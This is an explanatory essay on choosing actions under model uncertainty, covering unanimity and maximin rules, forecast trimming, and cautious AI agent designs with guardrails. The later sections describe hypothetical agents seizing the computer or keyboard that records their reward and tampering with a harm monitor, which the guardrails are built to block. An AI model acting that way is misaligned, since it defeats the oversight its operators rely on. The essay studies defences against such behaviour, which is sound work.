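# Should a cautious agent discard the one model that predicts disaster?

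## How one model can block an action

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it does not know their outcomes. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This requires probabilities, which people agree on for dice and roulette but not for a change in climate policy or an action that nobody has tried before.

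The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for situations with known or calculable probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, show how easily an ordinary decision can involve uncertainty rather than risk. In their example, John and Lisa, a couple who are both 70 and smoke, want to know their chances of heart disease before they buy insurance. Five online calculators put John's ten-year risk anywhere from 25% to 53%, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. Whether the insurance is worth its price may depend on which calculator they believe. The Bayesian school would have each of them settle on one probability and act on it, but Gilboa and Marinacci argue that the choice would be arbitrary and that it is more rational to admit ignorance than to pretend to know.

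John could also keep all five calculators. Each is, in effect, a *model*, a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action. The models that an agent consults before it acts make up its *model set*. An agent that keeps the whole set needs a rule for turning many expected values into one decision.

### Bewley's unanimity rule

The Yale economist Truman Bewley proposed such a rule. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, gave up completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. His agent prefers an action *f* to an action *g* only if *f* has the higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a set *C*:

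*f* is better than *g* if and only if E_p[u(*f*)] > E_p[u(*g*)] for every *p* in *C*

Here u is the agent's utility function and E_p is the expected value under the probabilities *p*. If some distributions favour *f* and others favour *g*, the agent prefers neither. As Gilboa and Marinacci explain, the theory requires the agent to rank any two lotteries whose odds it knows, so every gap in its preferences comes from ignorance about probabilities.

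Someone who cannot rank two options will still end up with one of them. Bewley therefore added an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves the *status quo* only for an alternative it prefers. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), he gave three ways of making inertia precise and defended it as rational. The resulting *unanimity rule*, which Bewley (2011) stated in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, is that the decision maker leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff according to all the distributions.

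Inertia is the contested part. Gilboa and Marinacci think it describes how organisations behave reasonably well, but add that many people consider it less than rational.

### Twenty models and one veto

Requiring unanimity gives every model in the set a veto. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) make this point about a board of experts advising a government, where one expert who ranks two policies in the opposite order from the others is enough to break the agreement.

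Take an agent with twenty models and one proposed action. The action pays +1 if all goes well and −100 in a disaster, and the status quo is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the expected value of acting is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100) = 1 − 101*p*

Nineteen of the models put *p* at 0.1%, which makes the action worth about +0.90. The twentieth puts it at 30%, which makes the action worth −29.3. The twentieth is a *lone model*, the only one in the set that predicts disaster from this action. Under the unanimity rule, the agent does not take the action.

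The lone model could have been much less extreme and still blocked the action. The expected value turns negative once *p* passes 1/101, a little under 1%, so a model that put the chance of disaster at 2% would have been enough. Having 1,999 optimistic models instead of nineteen would not help. The rule also ignores how credible a model is, and every model in the set counts in full. Adding models can therefore never free the agent to act, and may stop it. Bastianello and colleagues accept this drawback, that more opinions make disagreement more likely, when they enlarge their board of experts to spare the government decisions it would later regret.

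*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies the same veto to AI agents that act on stored memories, some of which may be out of date or forged. Before the agent does anything with side effects, a control layer draws up a set of plausible "worlds" and allows the action only if it is safe in every world that remains in the set. Suppose the agent's memory lists a folder as disposable. In one world that is still true, but in another the same path now points to shared results, which deletion would destroy. As long as the second world remains in the set, the agent may not delete the folder, however strongly its memory supports doing so. It can run a quick check, such as looking up who owns the path, or defer. The layer makes a yes-or-no judgement of safety in each world instead of calculating an expected value.

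Bewley's rule has a counterpart, under which one action counts as at least as good as another if at least one model rates it so. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) compare the drawbacks of the two rules in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*. Bewley's rule leaves some pairs of actions unranked. Its counterpart ranks every pair, but it may rate *f* at least as good as *g*, and *g* at least as good as *h*, without rating *f* at least as good as *h*.

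### How maximin differs

An older rule for the same problem is *maximin*, which Abraham Wald introduced into statistics. The agent finds the lowest expected utility that any model in the set assigns to each action, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Bastianello and colleagues treat this as a version of the precautionary principle, because the agent judges each policy by the assessment of the expert most pessimistic about it.

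When the status quo has a fixed value, maximin and unanimity agree. In the twenty-model example, the action's worst case is −29.3, which is below the status quo's 0, so a maximin agent also keeps the status quo. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) trace this behaviour to an axiom they name Caution, under which an agent takes the sure thing unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every distribution in the set. They concede that the axiom is "rather extreme" and illustrate this with a case close to the twenty-model example. One option is worth 1 in every state except one, where it is worth slightly less than 0, and the other is worth 0 for certain. If the set contains every probability distribution, an agent who follows Caution chooses the certain 0.

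The two rules can give different answers when the value of the status quo is uncertain. Unanimity compares the options model by model, which *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita et al., 2022) identifies as a key aspect of Bewley's theory. Maximin finds each option's worst case separately, and the two worst cases may come from different models. Suppose a government faces an epidemic and the status quo is to do nothing. In nineteen models, a lockdown is worth −10 and doing nothing is worth −50. In the twentieth, the disease is mild, so a lockdown is still worth −10 but doing nothing is worth −5. The twentieth model blocks the lockdown under unanimity, but under maximin the government compares −10 with −50 and locks down.

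The veto preserves the status quo, so it protects against disaster only when the status quo is safe. When the status quo is dangerous, a single model that underestimates the danger can keep the agent there. The twenty-model example doesn't address this problem because it fixes the status quo at 0.

Maximin is also used in AI. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised learning agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models. The agent can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that, given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never be the one to cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

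### Two ways to shrink the set

An agent that is blocked too often can drop some of its models. Decision theory allows this. Gilboa and colleagues point out that the set an agent uses to find its worst case need not include every distribution consistent with the evidence, and they cite earlier work in which it is a strict subset. Whether dropping models is reasonable depends on how the agent chooses which ones to keep.

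*Trimming by disagreement* means dropping a model because its predictions are far from the others'. An agent might discard the highest and lowest forecasts, or any forecast more than ten times the median. In the twenty-model example, the median chance of disaster is 0.1% and the lone model's figure is 300 times that, so either rule would drop it. The remaining models all assign the action a value of about +0.90, so the agent acts.

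*Trimming by evidence* drops a model because its *posterior weight* is low. An agent starts by giving each model a *prior weight*, its probability before the data come in. To get the posterior weights, it multiplies each prior weight by the probability that model gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measures a theory's plausibility by its posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter's agent trims this way, ranking its models by posterior weight and keeping them from the top down until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 95%.

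The two methods can treat the same model in opposite ways. Suppose the lone model has forecast past events much better than the other nineteen and now holds 60% of the posterior weight. An agent that trims by disagreement still discards it, because that method compares the models only with one another and doesn't use their past accuracy. An agent that trims by evidence keeps it and drops some of the nineteen first.

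### The argument against trimming

Bengio and colleagues describe a case that makes trimming look reckless. A committee of wise people has theories that fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm is safe if the correct member sides with the majority, but may hide the danger otherwise. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate that any member gives, it never understates the risk, because that estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's.

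Members of real committees are not equally wise, and Bengio and colleagues go on to correct for each theory's posterior weight. The case against trimming stops short of that correction. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Catastrophes are rare, so models have few past examples to learn from.
2. When an action would cause a catastrophe, few models therefore foresee it, and perhaps only one does.
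3. Trimming removes the few models that stand apart from the rest.
4. Trimming therefore tends to remove the models that foresee catastrophe.
5. An agent whose purpose is safety should not remove the models that foresee catastrophe.
6. Such an agent should therefore never trim.

Premise 3 fairly describes trimming by disagreement, but not trimming by evidence, which removes a lone model only if its posterior weight is low. To cover trimming by evidence as well, the argument needs another premise, that models which predict catastrophes also tend to have low posterior weight. This may sometimes be true, because a correct model can start with a small prior weight, and if it differs from its rivals only about an action nobody has tried, no past data will have raised its weight relative to theirs.

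Premise 1 also supports the opposing view. If catastrophes are rare, most actions that some model flags as disastrous may well be safe. Suppose one action in a thousand is catastrophic and a lone model predicts it, but lone models also predict disaster from 5% of the safe actions. The agent then faces about fifty mistaken vetoes for each correct one. The agent needs to know how likely a catastrophe is given that only one model predicts it, whereas Premise 2 concerns how many models predict a catastrophe given that one is coming.

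The committee's guarantee also depends on its including the correct theory. Akewar and Ranjan quantify this dependence. If the set contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α, an agent that acts only when the action is safe in every world in the set will take an unsafe action with probability at most α. The bound holds for a trimmed set as well as a full one, because it depends on the chance that the set lacks the true world, not on the set's size. A rule that drops many models may still be unlikely to drop the correct one.

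### Missed catastrophes and false alarms

An agent can err either by discarding a lone model that predicts disaster or by keeping it. A *missed catastrophe* occurs when the agent discards a model that was right and takes the disastrous action. A *false alarm* is a prediction of disaster from an action that is in fact safe. An agent that keeps the model behind a false alarm avoids the action and loses whatever it would have brought.

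In the twenty-model example, an agent that trims the lone model loses 29.3 in expectation if that model is right, while an agent that keeps it loses 0.90 if the other nineteen are right. The first loss is about 33 times the second, so the lone model needs little credence to justify holding back. If the agent takes a weighted average over all its models, the action breaks even when the lone model's weight is about 3%. With equal weights, each model has 5% and the average is −0.61, so a plain maximiser of expected utility would also refuse the action, without giving any model a veto.

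The unanimity rule makes a difference only when the lone model's weight is below about 3%. The rule still blocks the action then, whether the weight is 1% or one in a billion. This exposes the agent to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines what an agent does.

Akewar and Ranjan's simulations show both errors. An agent that acted on the single best-supported world took an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes. An agent that required safety in every retained world, and couldn't check further, reduced that to 2.5% but declined to act in 52.8% of episodes. When it could make up to two easy checks per episode, it found a safe action 97.4% of the time and took an unsafe one 2.6% of the time, so a safe action was nearly always available. An agent can easily check who owns a folder, but if the only way to test a prediction of disaster is to take the action, it has to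 decide with the models it already has.

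## What is lost when models are dropped for disagreeing

Forecasters often have many predictions and need a single one, and several of their methods for getting it amount to trimming by disagreement. The plain average is the usual starting point. In the twenty-model example, nineteen models put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and the lone model puts it at 30%, so the average is

(19 × 0.1% + 30%) / 20 ≈ 1.6%

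At 1.6% the action is worth −0.61, so an agent that goes by the average does not act.

### Trimmed means, medians and distances

To calculate a *trimmed mean*, the agent sorts the forecasts, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of the twenty removes one of the 0.1% forecasts and the 30% forecast. The other eighteen average 0.1%, so the action is worth +0.90 and the agent takes it.

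*From Many Models, One* (2025) defines the *median* as the middle forecast or, for an even number of forecasts, the average of the two central ones. The tenth and eleventh of the twenty forecasts are both 0.1%, so the agent again acts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the median as the most extreme form of this kind of trimming, because it gives zero weight to everything except the centre. Far more than one model can therefore dissent without changing the median. If nine of the twenty models said 30%, the average would be 13.6% and the median would still be 0.1%.

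A third method measures how far each forecast lies from the others. Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026), in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, apply it to ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that a weather centre produces by running its model many times with slightly different starting conditions or physics. Each run, or member, traces one possible track for the storm. The method has four steps:

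1. Find the mean and median position of the storm at each time.
2. Score each member by its average distance from those positions, with extra weight on days four to six, when tracks tend to separate.
3. Drop the 20% of members with the highest scores.
4. Average the tracks that remain.

A 20% cut removes four of the twenty models. The model that predicts disaster goes first, because it is 29.9 percentage points from the median. The other nineteen are tied, so the agent arbitrarily removes three of them, and the remaining sixteen average 0.1%.

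All three methods turn "do not act" into "act", and they would do so even if the lone model said that disaster was certain.

Under a weighted average, the lone model blocks the action as long as its weight stays above the break-even figure of about 3%. With equal weights, adding 14 optimistic models would cut its weight from 5% to 2.9% (1 in 34), and the agent would act. Averaging can therefore override a lone model too, but only gradually, while trimming sets its weight to zero at once, whatever it was before.

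### The committee member in the minority

The strongest form of the objection to trimming comes from the committee that Bengio and colleagues describe. They point out that averaging the members' estimates of harm amounts to a vote with equal weights, in which the member with the correct theory may be outvoted.

Suppose the committee's twenty members hold the twenty forecasts above. If each is equally likely to have the correct theory, the lone member has a 5% chance of being right. Disagreeing with the others doesn't reduce that chance, since all the theories fit the data equally well. But an agent that trims treats it as zero. At the committee's odds, the action it takes is worth −0.61 on average, and −29.3 if the lone member is right.

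The argument doesn't depend on any special aversion to risk. Trimming here is a plain mistake about probabilities.

The argument depends on the members being equally credible, which Bengio and colleagues do not assume in their harm bounds. If the lone member's weight were 1%, the average chance of disaster would be 0.4% and acting would be the better choice. An agent that dropped the member for disagreeing would then be right, but only by luck, because it ignores the weights.

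If nineteen teams worked separately, with different data and methods, and all arrived at 0.1%, their agreement should lower our confidence in a twentieth model that disagrees. But models are rarely so independent. Wang and colleagues note that the members of a weather ensemble can share biases, so a tight cluster of predicted tracks may still be far from the storm's actual path. Howerton and colleagues warn that every epidemic model may contain the same wrong assumption because the modelers share the same gaps in knowledge. When models depend on the same assumption, agreement among nineteen of them provides little more evidence than one model would.

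### Risk inside models and risk between them

Trimming removes the information about catastrophe only when that information is in the models that the agent drops. The three sets of forecasts below all have the same average, but trimming changes only one of them.

| The twenty forecasts | Average | Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | Decision after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty say 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | Do not act |
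| Ten say 0.1%, ten say 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | Do not act |
| Nineteen say 0.1%, one says 30% | 1.6% | 0.1% | Act |

In the top row, every model reflects the *tail risk*, the probability of a rare and very bad outcome, so the agent could drop nineteen of the twenty and still account for it. In the bottom row, one model contributes 1.5 of the 1.6 percentage points of estimated risk, so trimming it removes about 94% of the estimate. Disagreement alone doesn't cause this loss. In the middle row, the models are evenly split, and enough of those predicting high risk survive trimming to leave the average unchanged. Trimming loses the tail risk when so few models reflect it that the agent drops them all.

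Howerton and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. When a forecaster averages the models' probabilities, the variance of the result is

(average of the models' variances) + (variance of the models' means)

The variance of the models' combined prediction is the sum of two terms, uncertainty within the models and disagreement between them. In one example, a model predicts 100 cases of a disease with a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts 120 with a standard deviation of 5. If the models are weighted equally, the first term is 62.5 and the second is 100, so most of the variance comes from disagreement.

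A forecaster can also average the two models' values at each quantile, a method called the Vincent average. This gives a single bell curve centred on 110, with a standard deviation of 7.5, which no longer shows that the models disagree. The chance of more than 130 cases is about 1.2% if the forecaster averages probabilities but only 0.4% under the Vincent average, so most of the tail risk disappears even though the forecaster keeps both models.

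Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between these methods according to why the models differ. The forecaster should keep the disagreement if each model describes a different way the world might be, and average it away if the models are noisy attempts to describe the same thing. Keeping mere noise exaggerates the chance of extreme events and may prompt drastic measures, while discarding real disagreement can leave people unprepared. The agent therefore needs to find out whether the lone model's 30% comes from a different theory of how the action works or from an error in its data, which the model's distance from the others can't show.

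### False alarms, optimists and one-sided trimming

Trimming removes errors as well as warnings. A 30% estimate is equally far from the other models' estimates whether it is right or the result of a misplaced decimal point, so trimming drops the model either way.

A rule that drops models for disagreeing cannot remove a lone corrupted forecast and keep a lone correct one. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) proves a related result for a family of regression methods. Small changes in the distribution of the data lead to only small changes in the estimate if and only if the method discards the largest errors. The theorem concerns data points rather than models, so it is only an analogy. But the protection has a similar drawback, since an estimate that no single corrupted forecast can move cannot be moved by a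 single correct forecast either.

Trimming can also remove a model that is too optimistic. In the epidemic example, dropping the one model that treats the disease as mild allows the government to lock down. Trimming may therefore prevent a catastrophe when the status quo is the dangerous option.

However, symmetric trimming, which drops equal numbers of models from both ends of the range, tends to lower estimates of rare dangers. If nineteen of twenty models put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, the twentieth can lower the average by at most 0.005 percentage points, because its estimate can't go below zero, but it can raise the average by almost five points.

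An agent can instead trim from one end only. If it drops only the highest forecast, it gets 0.1% again. If it drops the lowest forecasts, its estimate rises:

- with one dropped, the average is 1.7%
- with ten dropped, it is 3.1%
- with nineteen dropped, only the lone model's 30% is left

Depending on how many optimists it drops, the committee can thus use any rule from the plain average to its most cautious one, which adopts the highest estimate that any member gives. An objection to all trimming would also have to apply to trimming the optimists, even though that makes the agent more careful.

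### Why forecasters trim

Forecasters trim because it often makes their predictions more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested the distance-based method on 138 tropical cyclones from 2016 to 2024 that reached Category 4 or 5. They checked 1,181 forecasts, made with ensembles from three weather centres, against the storms' real tracks. Compared with the average of all the members, trimming reduced the mean error by 8.0% in the first two days, 13.4% on days three and four, and 16.1% (about 96 kilometres) on days five and six.

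Trimming cut the error by 21.5% in forecasts whose members were widely scattered and made almost no difference to the rest. It improved between 52.8% and 57.8% of forecasts, depending on the weather centre, so the large average gain came from a modest majority. Wang and colleagues chose to trim 20% after trying different fractions on the same archive of storms, which may make the benefit look slightly larger than it is.

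Another method in the comparison is closer to trimming by evidence. It waits 24 hours, then drops the members furthest from the real storm. It improved a larger share of forecasts, between 64.6% and 69.2%, but its benefit faded to 2.4% by days five and six. A member that is accurate on the first day may still be wrong about the winds that steer the storm later.

Another method, which grouped similar tracks and dropped the small groups, made one centre's forecasts up to 9% worse at some lead times. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the possible tracks split, the real storm may follow the branch with fewer members. They warn that a distant branch dropped by their best method may also be a plausible alternative, and recommend publishing the trimmed track alongside the full ensemble. A forecaster who does this gets a better central estimate and can still consult the outliers.

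Taylor and Wang (2025) tested trimming on forecasts of financial risk. In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, they combined up to ninety methods of forecasting two measures of loss for six stock indices. *Value-at-risk* is the loss that an investor should exceed on only a given share of days, here 2.5%. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on those days. They tested the combined forecasts on 1,800 days per index, using five scores designed for these measures.

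The table gives the percentage by which each method of combining the forecasts beat a simple benchmark, averaged over the scores and indices. The window is the number of past days Taylor and Wang used to fit the methods.

| Combination | 90 methods, 1,800-day window | 6 methods, 1,800-day window | 90 methods, 900-day window | 6 methods, 900-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the least extreme forecasts | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
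| Plain average | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Drop equally from both ends | 14.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Drop the most extreme forecasts | 13.8 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

Dropping the most alarming forecasts did worst in every column, and also in the intermediate pools of 14 and 27 methods. Taylor and Wang conclude that the large pool tended to understate risk, which explains why removing the calmest forecasts helped there. The differences are small, and on most of the indices a statistical test could not rule out any of the four as the best. Still, the result counts against discarding the most pessimistic forecasts. With the longer window, weighting the methods by their past accuracy did slightly better than any of the four, scoring 14.5 with ninety methods and 14.9 with six.

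Howerton, Runge and their co-authors also tested trimming in epidemic forecasting. They simulated an outbreak with five models, one of which assumed a much higher rate of transmission than the others. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging the probabilities improved the prediction of peak cases in 69% of simulated outcomes. But they had deliberately set the outlier's rate outside the range of every simulated future, so the simulation could only show that trimming helps when the outlying model is wrong.

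*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 rounds of projections, each combining the work of four to nine teams. The hub's main method dropped the highest and lowest values, and it scored better than either keeping every value or taking the median. Its 95% intervals were still too narrow, missing about one outcome in five instead of one in twenty. Trimming may not be the cause, since a typical individual model's intervals missed more than half of the outcomes.

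The combined forecast, the hub's best-scoring method, was weakest when the epidemic was growing and hospitals most needed a warning. Its median correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospitalisations or deaths rose, compared with 44% of those in which they fell. A projection from the upper end of the range identified 46% of the increases, but did worse when the numbers were flat.

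### Average accuracy and rare disasters

These studies mostly measured average accuracy. Wang and colleagues studied extreme storms, but they scored the ordinary distance between the predicted and actual tracks. The COVID-19 evaluation averaged its main score over all the weeks in which the hub's assumptions were plausible. Taylor and Wang did score the tail, but the bad days in it occur about once every forty trading days, so 1,800 days of data should have included around 45 of them for each index. An agent considering an action that nobody has tried has no record of bad outcomes to learn from.

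A forecasting error can reverse a decision while barely changing the forecaster's average score. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1.6%. A forecaster who always says 1.6% has an expected score of 0.01574, and one who always says 0.1% has 0.01597. The scores differ by only about 1.4%, yet the agent would act if it believed the 0.1% forecast and hold back if it believed the 1.6% one. There is about an even chance that 43 such actions would pass without a disaster, and until one happened, the forecaster who said 0.1% would have the better score.

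Other *proper* scoring rules share the Brier score's problem. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) notes that such rules may give the tail too little weight because they average over the whole distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports the stronger result that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts that differ in their extreme tails. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that judging forecasts of rare events can take a very large sample even when a suitable score exists.

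Scoring only the occasions when disaster struck would not solve this, because it would ignore false alarms. A forecaster who predicted disaster every day would get a perfect record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) discusses this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Weather forecasters can avoid it with scores that cover every occasion but give more weight to high values, such as the threshold-weighted scores in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025). These scores work for heavy rain, which falls often enough to provide sufficient data.

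How reliable trimming must be also depends on how much harm a mistake does. A cyclone forecaster can gain from a method that helps in 55% of cases if its failures are about as large as its successes. In the twenty-model example, wrongly dropping the lone model does about 33 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, so dropping it is worthwhile only if lone predictions of disaster are wrong at least 97% of the time. To test that, someone would have to record the disasters that only one model predicted and count how many happened. The forecasting studies instead measured how much closer the average came to the truth.

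## Dropping models by the evidence against them

Dropping models by the evidence against them can also remove a correct model, if that model started with little weight or a run of misleading data counted against it. Two designs for cautious agents drop models this way, and each has a proof that gives an upper bound on the probability that doing so causes harm.

### Two ways to cut by weight

Cohen and Hutter use a number β between 0 and 1 to determine which models their agent drops. The agent adds models to a set, highest weight first, until their combined weight exceeds β, and drops the rest. It then picks the policy (a rule for choosing actions in every situation) with the best worst case across the models it kept. At β = 0.95, the dropped models together hold less than 5% of the weight, so the agent never drops a model that holds 5% or more.

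Bengio and colleagues test the models one at a time. Their agent keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is never more than 100%, so any model with a weight of α or more is kept. The agent then uses each kept model to estimate the probability that the proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail, a check that runs before the agent acts, rejects the action if any of these probabilities is above a threshold C.

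Suppose the lone model in the twenty-model example has 1% of the weight and the other nineteen share the rest equally. At β = 0.95 the agent drops the lone model, because the other nineteen already cover 99%. The agent keeps it at β = 0.995, and also at α = 0.25%. If the agent keeps the lone model and C is 1%, that model's estimate of 30% blocks the action.

The two rules can differ a great deal when there are many models. If a thousand models each have 0.1% of the weight, an agent with β = 0.95 keeps 951 of them. An agent with α = 0.25% keeps only 400, because from the 401st model onwards, each model's 0.1% is less than 0.25% of the running total. The 600 models it drops hold 60% of the weight. An α small enough for a cautious agent with twenty models is therefore too large for one with a thousand.

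### Why the true model survives

Assume for now that one model in the set is true, meaning that the data follow the probabilities it gives. Its posterior weight will still rise and fall with luck. Say two models of a coin start with half the weight each. The true one puts the chance of heads at 50% and the other at 80%. If the coin lands heads, the true model's weight drops to 38.5%, and if it lands tails, the weight rises to 71.4%. The inverses of these weights are 2.6 and 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average inverse is 2, which is also the inverse of the true model's starting weight.

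This is no accident of the numbers. Let *w* be the true model's current weight, *p*(*z*) the probability it gives to an observation *z*, and *m*(*z*) the average probability that all the models give to *z*, weighted by their current weights. Bayes' rule gives

new inverse weight = *m*(*z*) / (*w* × *p*(*z*))

Because the model is true, *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*). The expected inverse weight after the next observation is therefore the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by *p*(*z*). The *p*(*z*) cancels, which leaves the sum of the *m*(*z*) divided by *w*. The *m*(*z*) are probabilities that sum to at most 1, so the expected inverse weight is at most 1/*w*, the present inverse weight.

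A quantity that never rises in expectation is called a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a share can't have a negative price, the chance that it ever reaches *k* times its starting price is at most 1/*k*. Otherwise an investor could buy at the start, sell on reaching that price and expect a profit. This result is known as Ville's inequality. The inverse weight reaches *k* times its starting value exactly when the weight falls to 1/*k* of the prior, so setting *k* = 1/δ gives

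with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ × P(truth)

where P(truth) is the true model's prior weight. An agent that sets α below δ × P(truth) therefore has at least a 1 − δ chance of keeping the true model at every step of its life. With twenty equally weighted models, P(truth) is 1/20. If δ is 5%, any α below 0.25% will do.

While the true model is in the set, the committee's guarantee holds, and the members no longer have to be equally credible.

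This result also answers part of the argument against trimming. The bound depends on the true model's prior weight and not on what the other models predict, so it protects a correct lone model as well as a correct popular one. The agent would drop the lone model only if its nineteen rivals predicted the observations better, which they are unlikely to do for long if the lone model is true.

The objection still holds when the true model's prior weight is small. If that weight is one in a million, α has to be below 0.000005% to give the same 95% assurance.

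The bound can't be improved much either. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true model gives the first observation a probability of δ, its only rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two models agree about everything afterwards. If δ and the prior on the true model are both 5%, there is a 5% chance that the observation occurs and cuts the true model's weight to about 0.26%. Later data can't restore that weight because the models make the same predictions about it, so an agent with α = 1% would drop the true model permanently.

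Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't require dropping any models. The agent multiplies each model's estimate of harm by its posterior weight, takes the largest result and divides it by δ × P(truth). With equal weights, the lone model's 30% estimate gives a bound of 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.0025 = 6, which is useless here because a probability can't exceed 1. Trimming models by the evidence against them makes the bound tight enough to use.

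When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two models are identical, the posterior concentrates on the true model. The agent can then follow a simpler rule and use a single cautious model, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm. After enough observations, this model will not understate the risk. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and it does not cover most agents that learn while they act, because their choices affect what they observe.

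### A false model that keeps the agent safe

Keeping the true model μ in the set would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe by Cohen and Hutter's agent. The agent's models predict reward, not harm, and its rewards could be high even after a catastrophe, for instance if it has taken control of the computer that records them. The true model would correctly predict those high rewards, so it would give the agent no reason to avoid the catastrophe.

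Their proof therefore relies on another model. Let E be an event that has not happened yet, such as someone pressing a certain red button. The model μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and predicts zero reward forever after. This is a *contrived model*, one that fits the data but predicts disaster because of an added clause that no evidence supports.

No evidence can count against the clause before E happens, either. Until then, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. Their ratio stays at its prior value, which Cohen and Hutter call c_E. If μ_E starts with a thousandth of μ's weight, it still has a thousandth of μ's weight after a million observations without E.

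The proof then goes as follows:

1. By the supermartingale argument, the weight of μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value, w(μ).
2. The weight of μ_E is c_E times that of μ, so it is unlikely to fall far below c_E × w(μ).
3. As long as the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent keeps μ_E in its set.
4. While μ_E is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest there is.
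5. The agent therefore chooses some action with a better worst case. If there is none, it hands the decision to its mentor.

The chance that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is thus at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The denominator is the prior weight of μ_E. Suppose w(μ) is 5% and c_E is 1/1,000, so μ_E has a prior weight of 0.005%. At β = 0.95 the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing. To lower it to 1%, the agent must set β to 0.9999995, and the models it drops can then hold at most one two-millionth of the weight.

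| Prior weight of the true model, w(μ) | c_E | β needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/1,000 | 0.9999995 |
| 90% | 1/1,000 | 0.999991 |
| 5% | 1/1,000,000 | 0.9999999995 |
| 90% | 1/1,000,000 | 0.999999991 |

Cohen and Hutter think w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor can take all the actions at first. The agent can then treat its posterior as a new prior, in which μ may already have a large weight. But this doesn't help with c_E, because the ratio between the two models does not change.

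A more complicated event has a smaller c_E and so needs a higher β. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, a ratio of 1/1,000 allows about ten bits for the clause about E. In a post introducing the design, Cohen gives the example event "Everyone is probably about to be dead". If recognising that event took a hundred bits and w(μ) were 5%, β would have to begin with 33 nines.

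In return, the designers don't have to define the catastrophe, only set an upper limit on the computation needed to recognise one. Cohen and Hutter give the agent every model that a computer can run within chosen limits of time and memory, which includes a μ_E for every event that takes little enough computation to check. A single value of β also covers many events. If μ never loses enough weight for the agent to drop a μ_E with c_E = 1/1,000, the agent also keeps every such model with a higher c_E.

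So far, the reason for keeping a lone model has been that it might be right. Here, though, the model that protects the agent is almost certainly wrong, since most buttons do not end all reward forever. If the agent dropped contrived models like this one, it would lose the guarantee. In Bengio and colleagues' design, by contrast, the true model provides the protection, and contrived models only add false alarms.

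Their design faces a similar pair of models, though. In one, "harm" means actual harm, and in the other it means harm recorded by the monitoring system. The two make the same predictions while the monitoring works, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. If the monitoring fails, the data will favour the wrong model, because the agent learns from the records. A low enough α keeps both models in the set until the monitoring fails, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the monitor if the correct model counts tampering as harm.

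In Cohen's informal example, the cautious model isn't contrived. An advanced agent in Oxford has two explanations for its rewards: they depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. If the agent believed only the second explanation, it would have a reason to seize the keyboard. But if it keeps both in its set, that plan has a poor worst case, because the agent expects the operators to be unhappy about it and the first explanation then predicts low rewards. Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough here than for the event in which everyone is about to die, because both explanations are simple and fit the data well.

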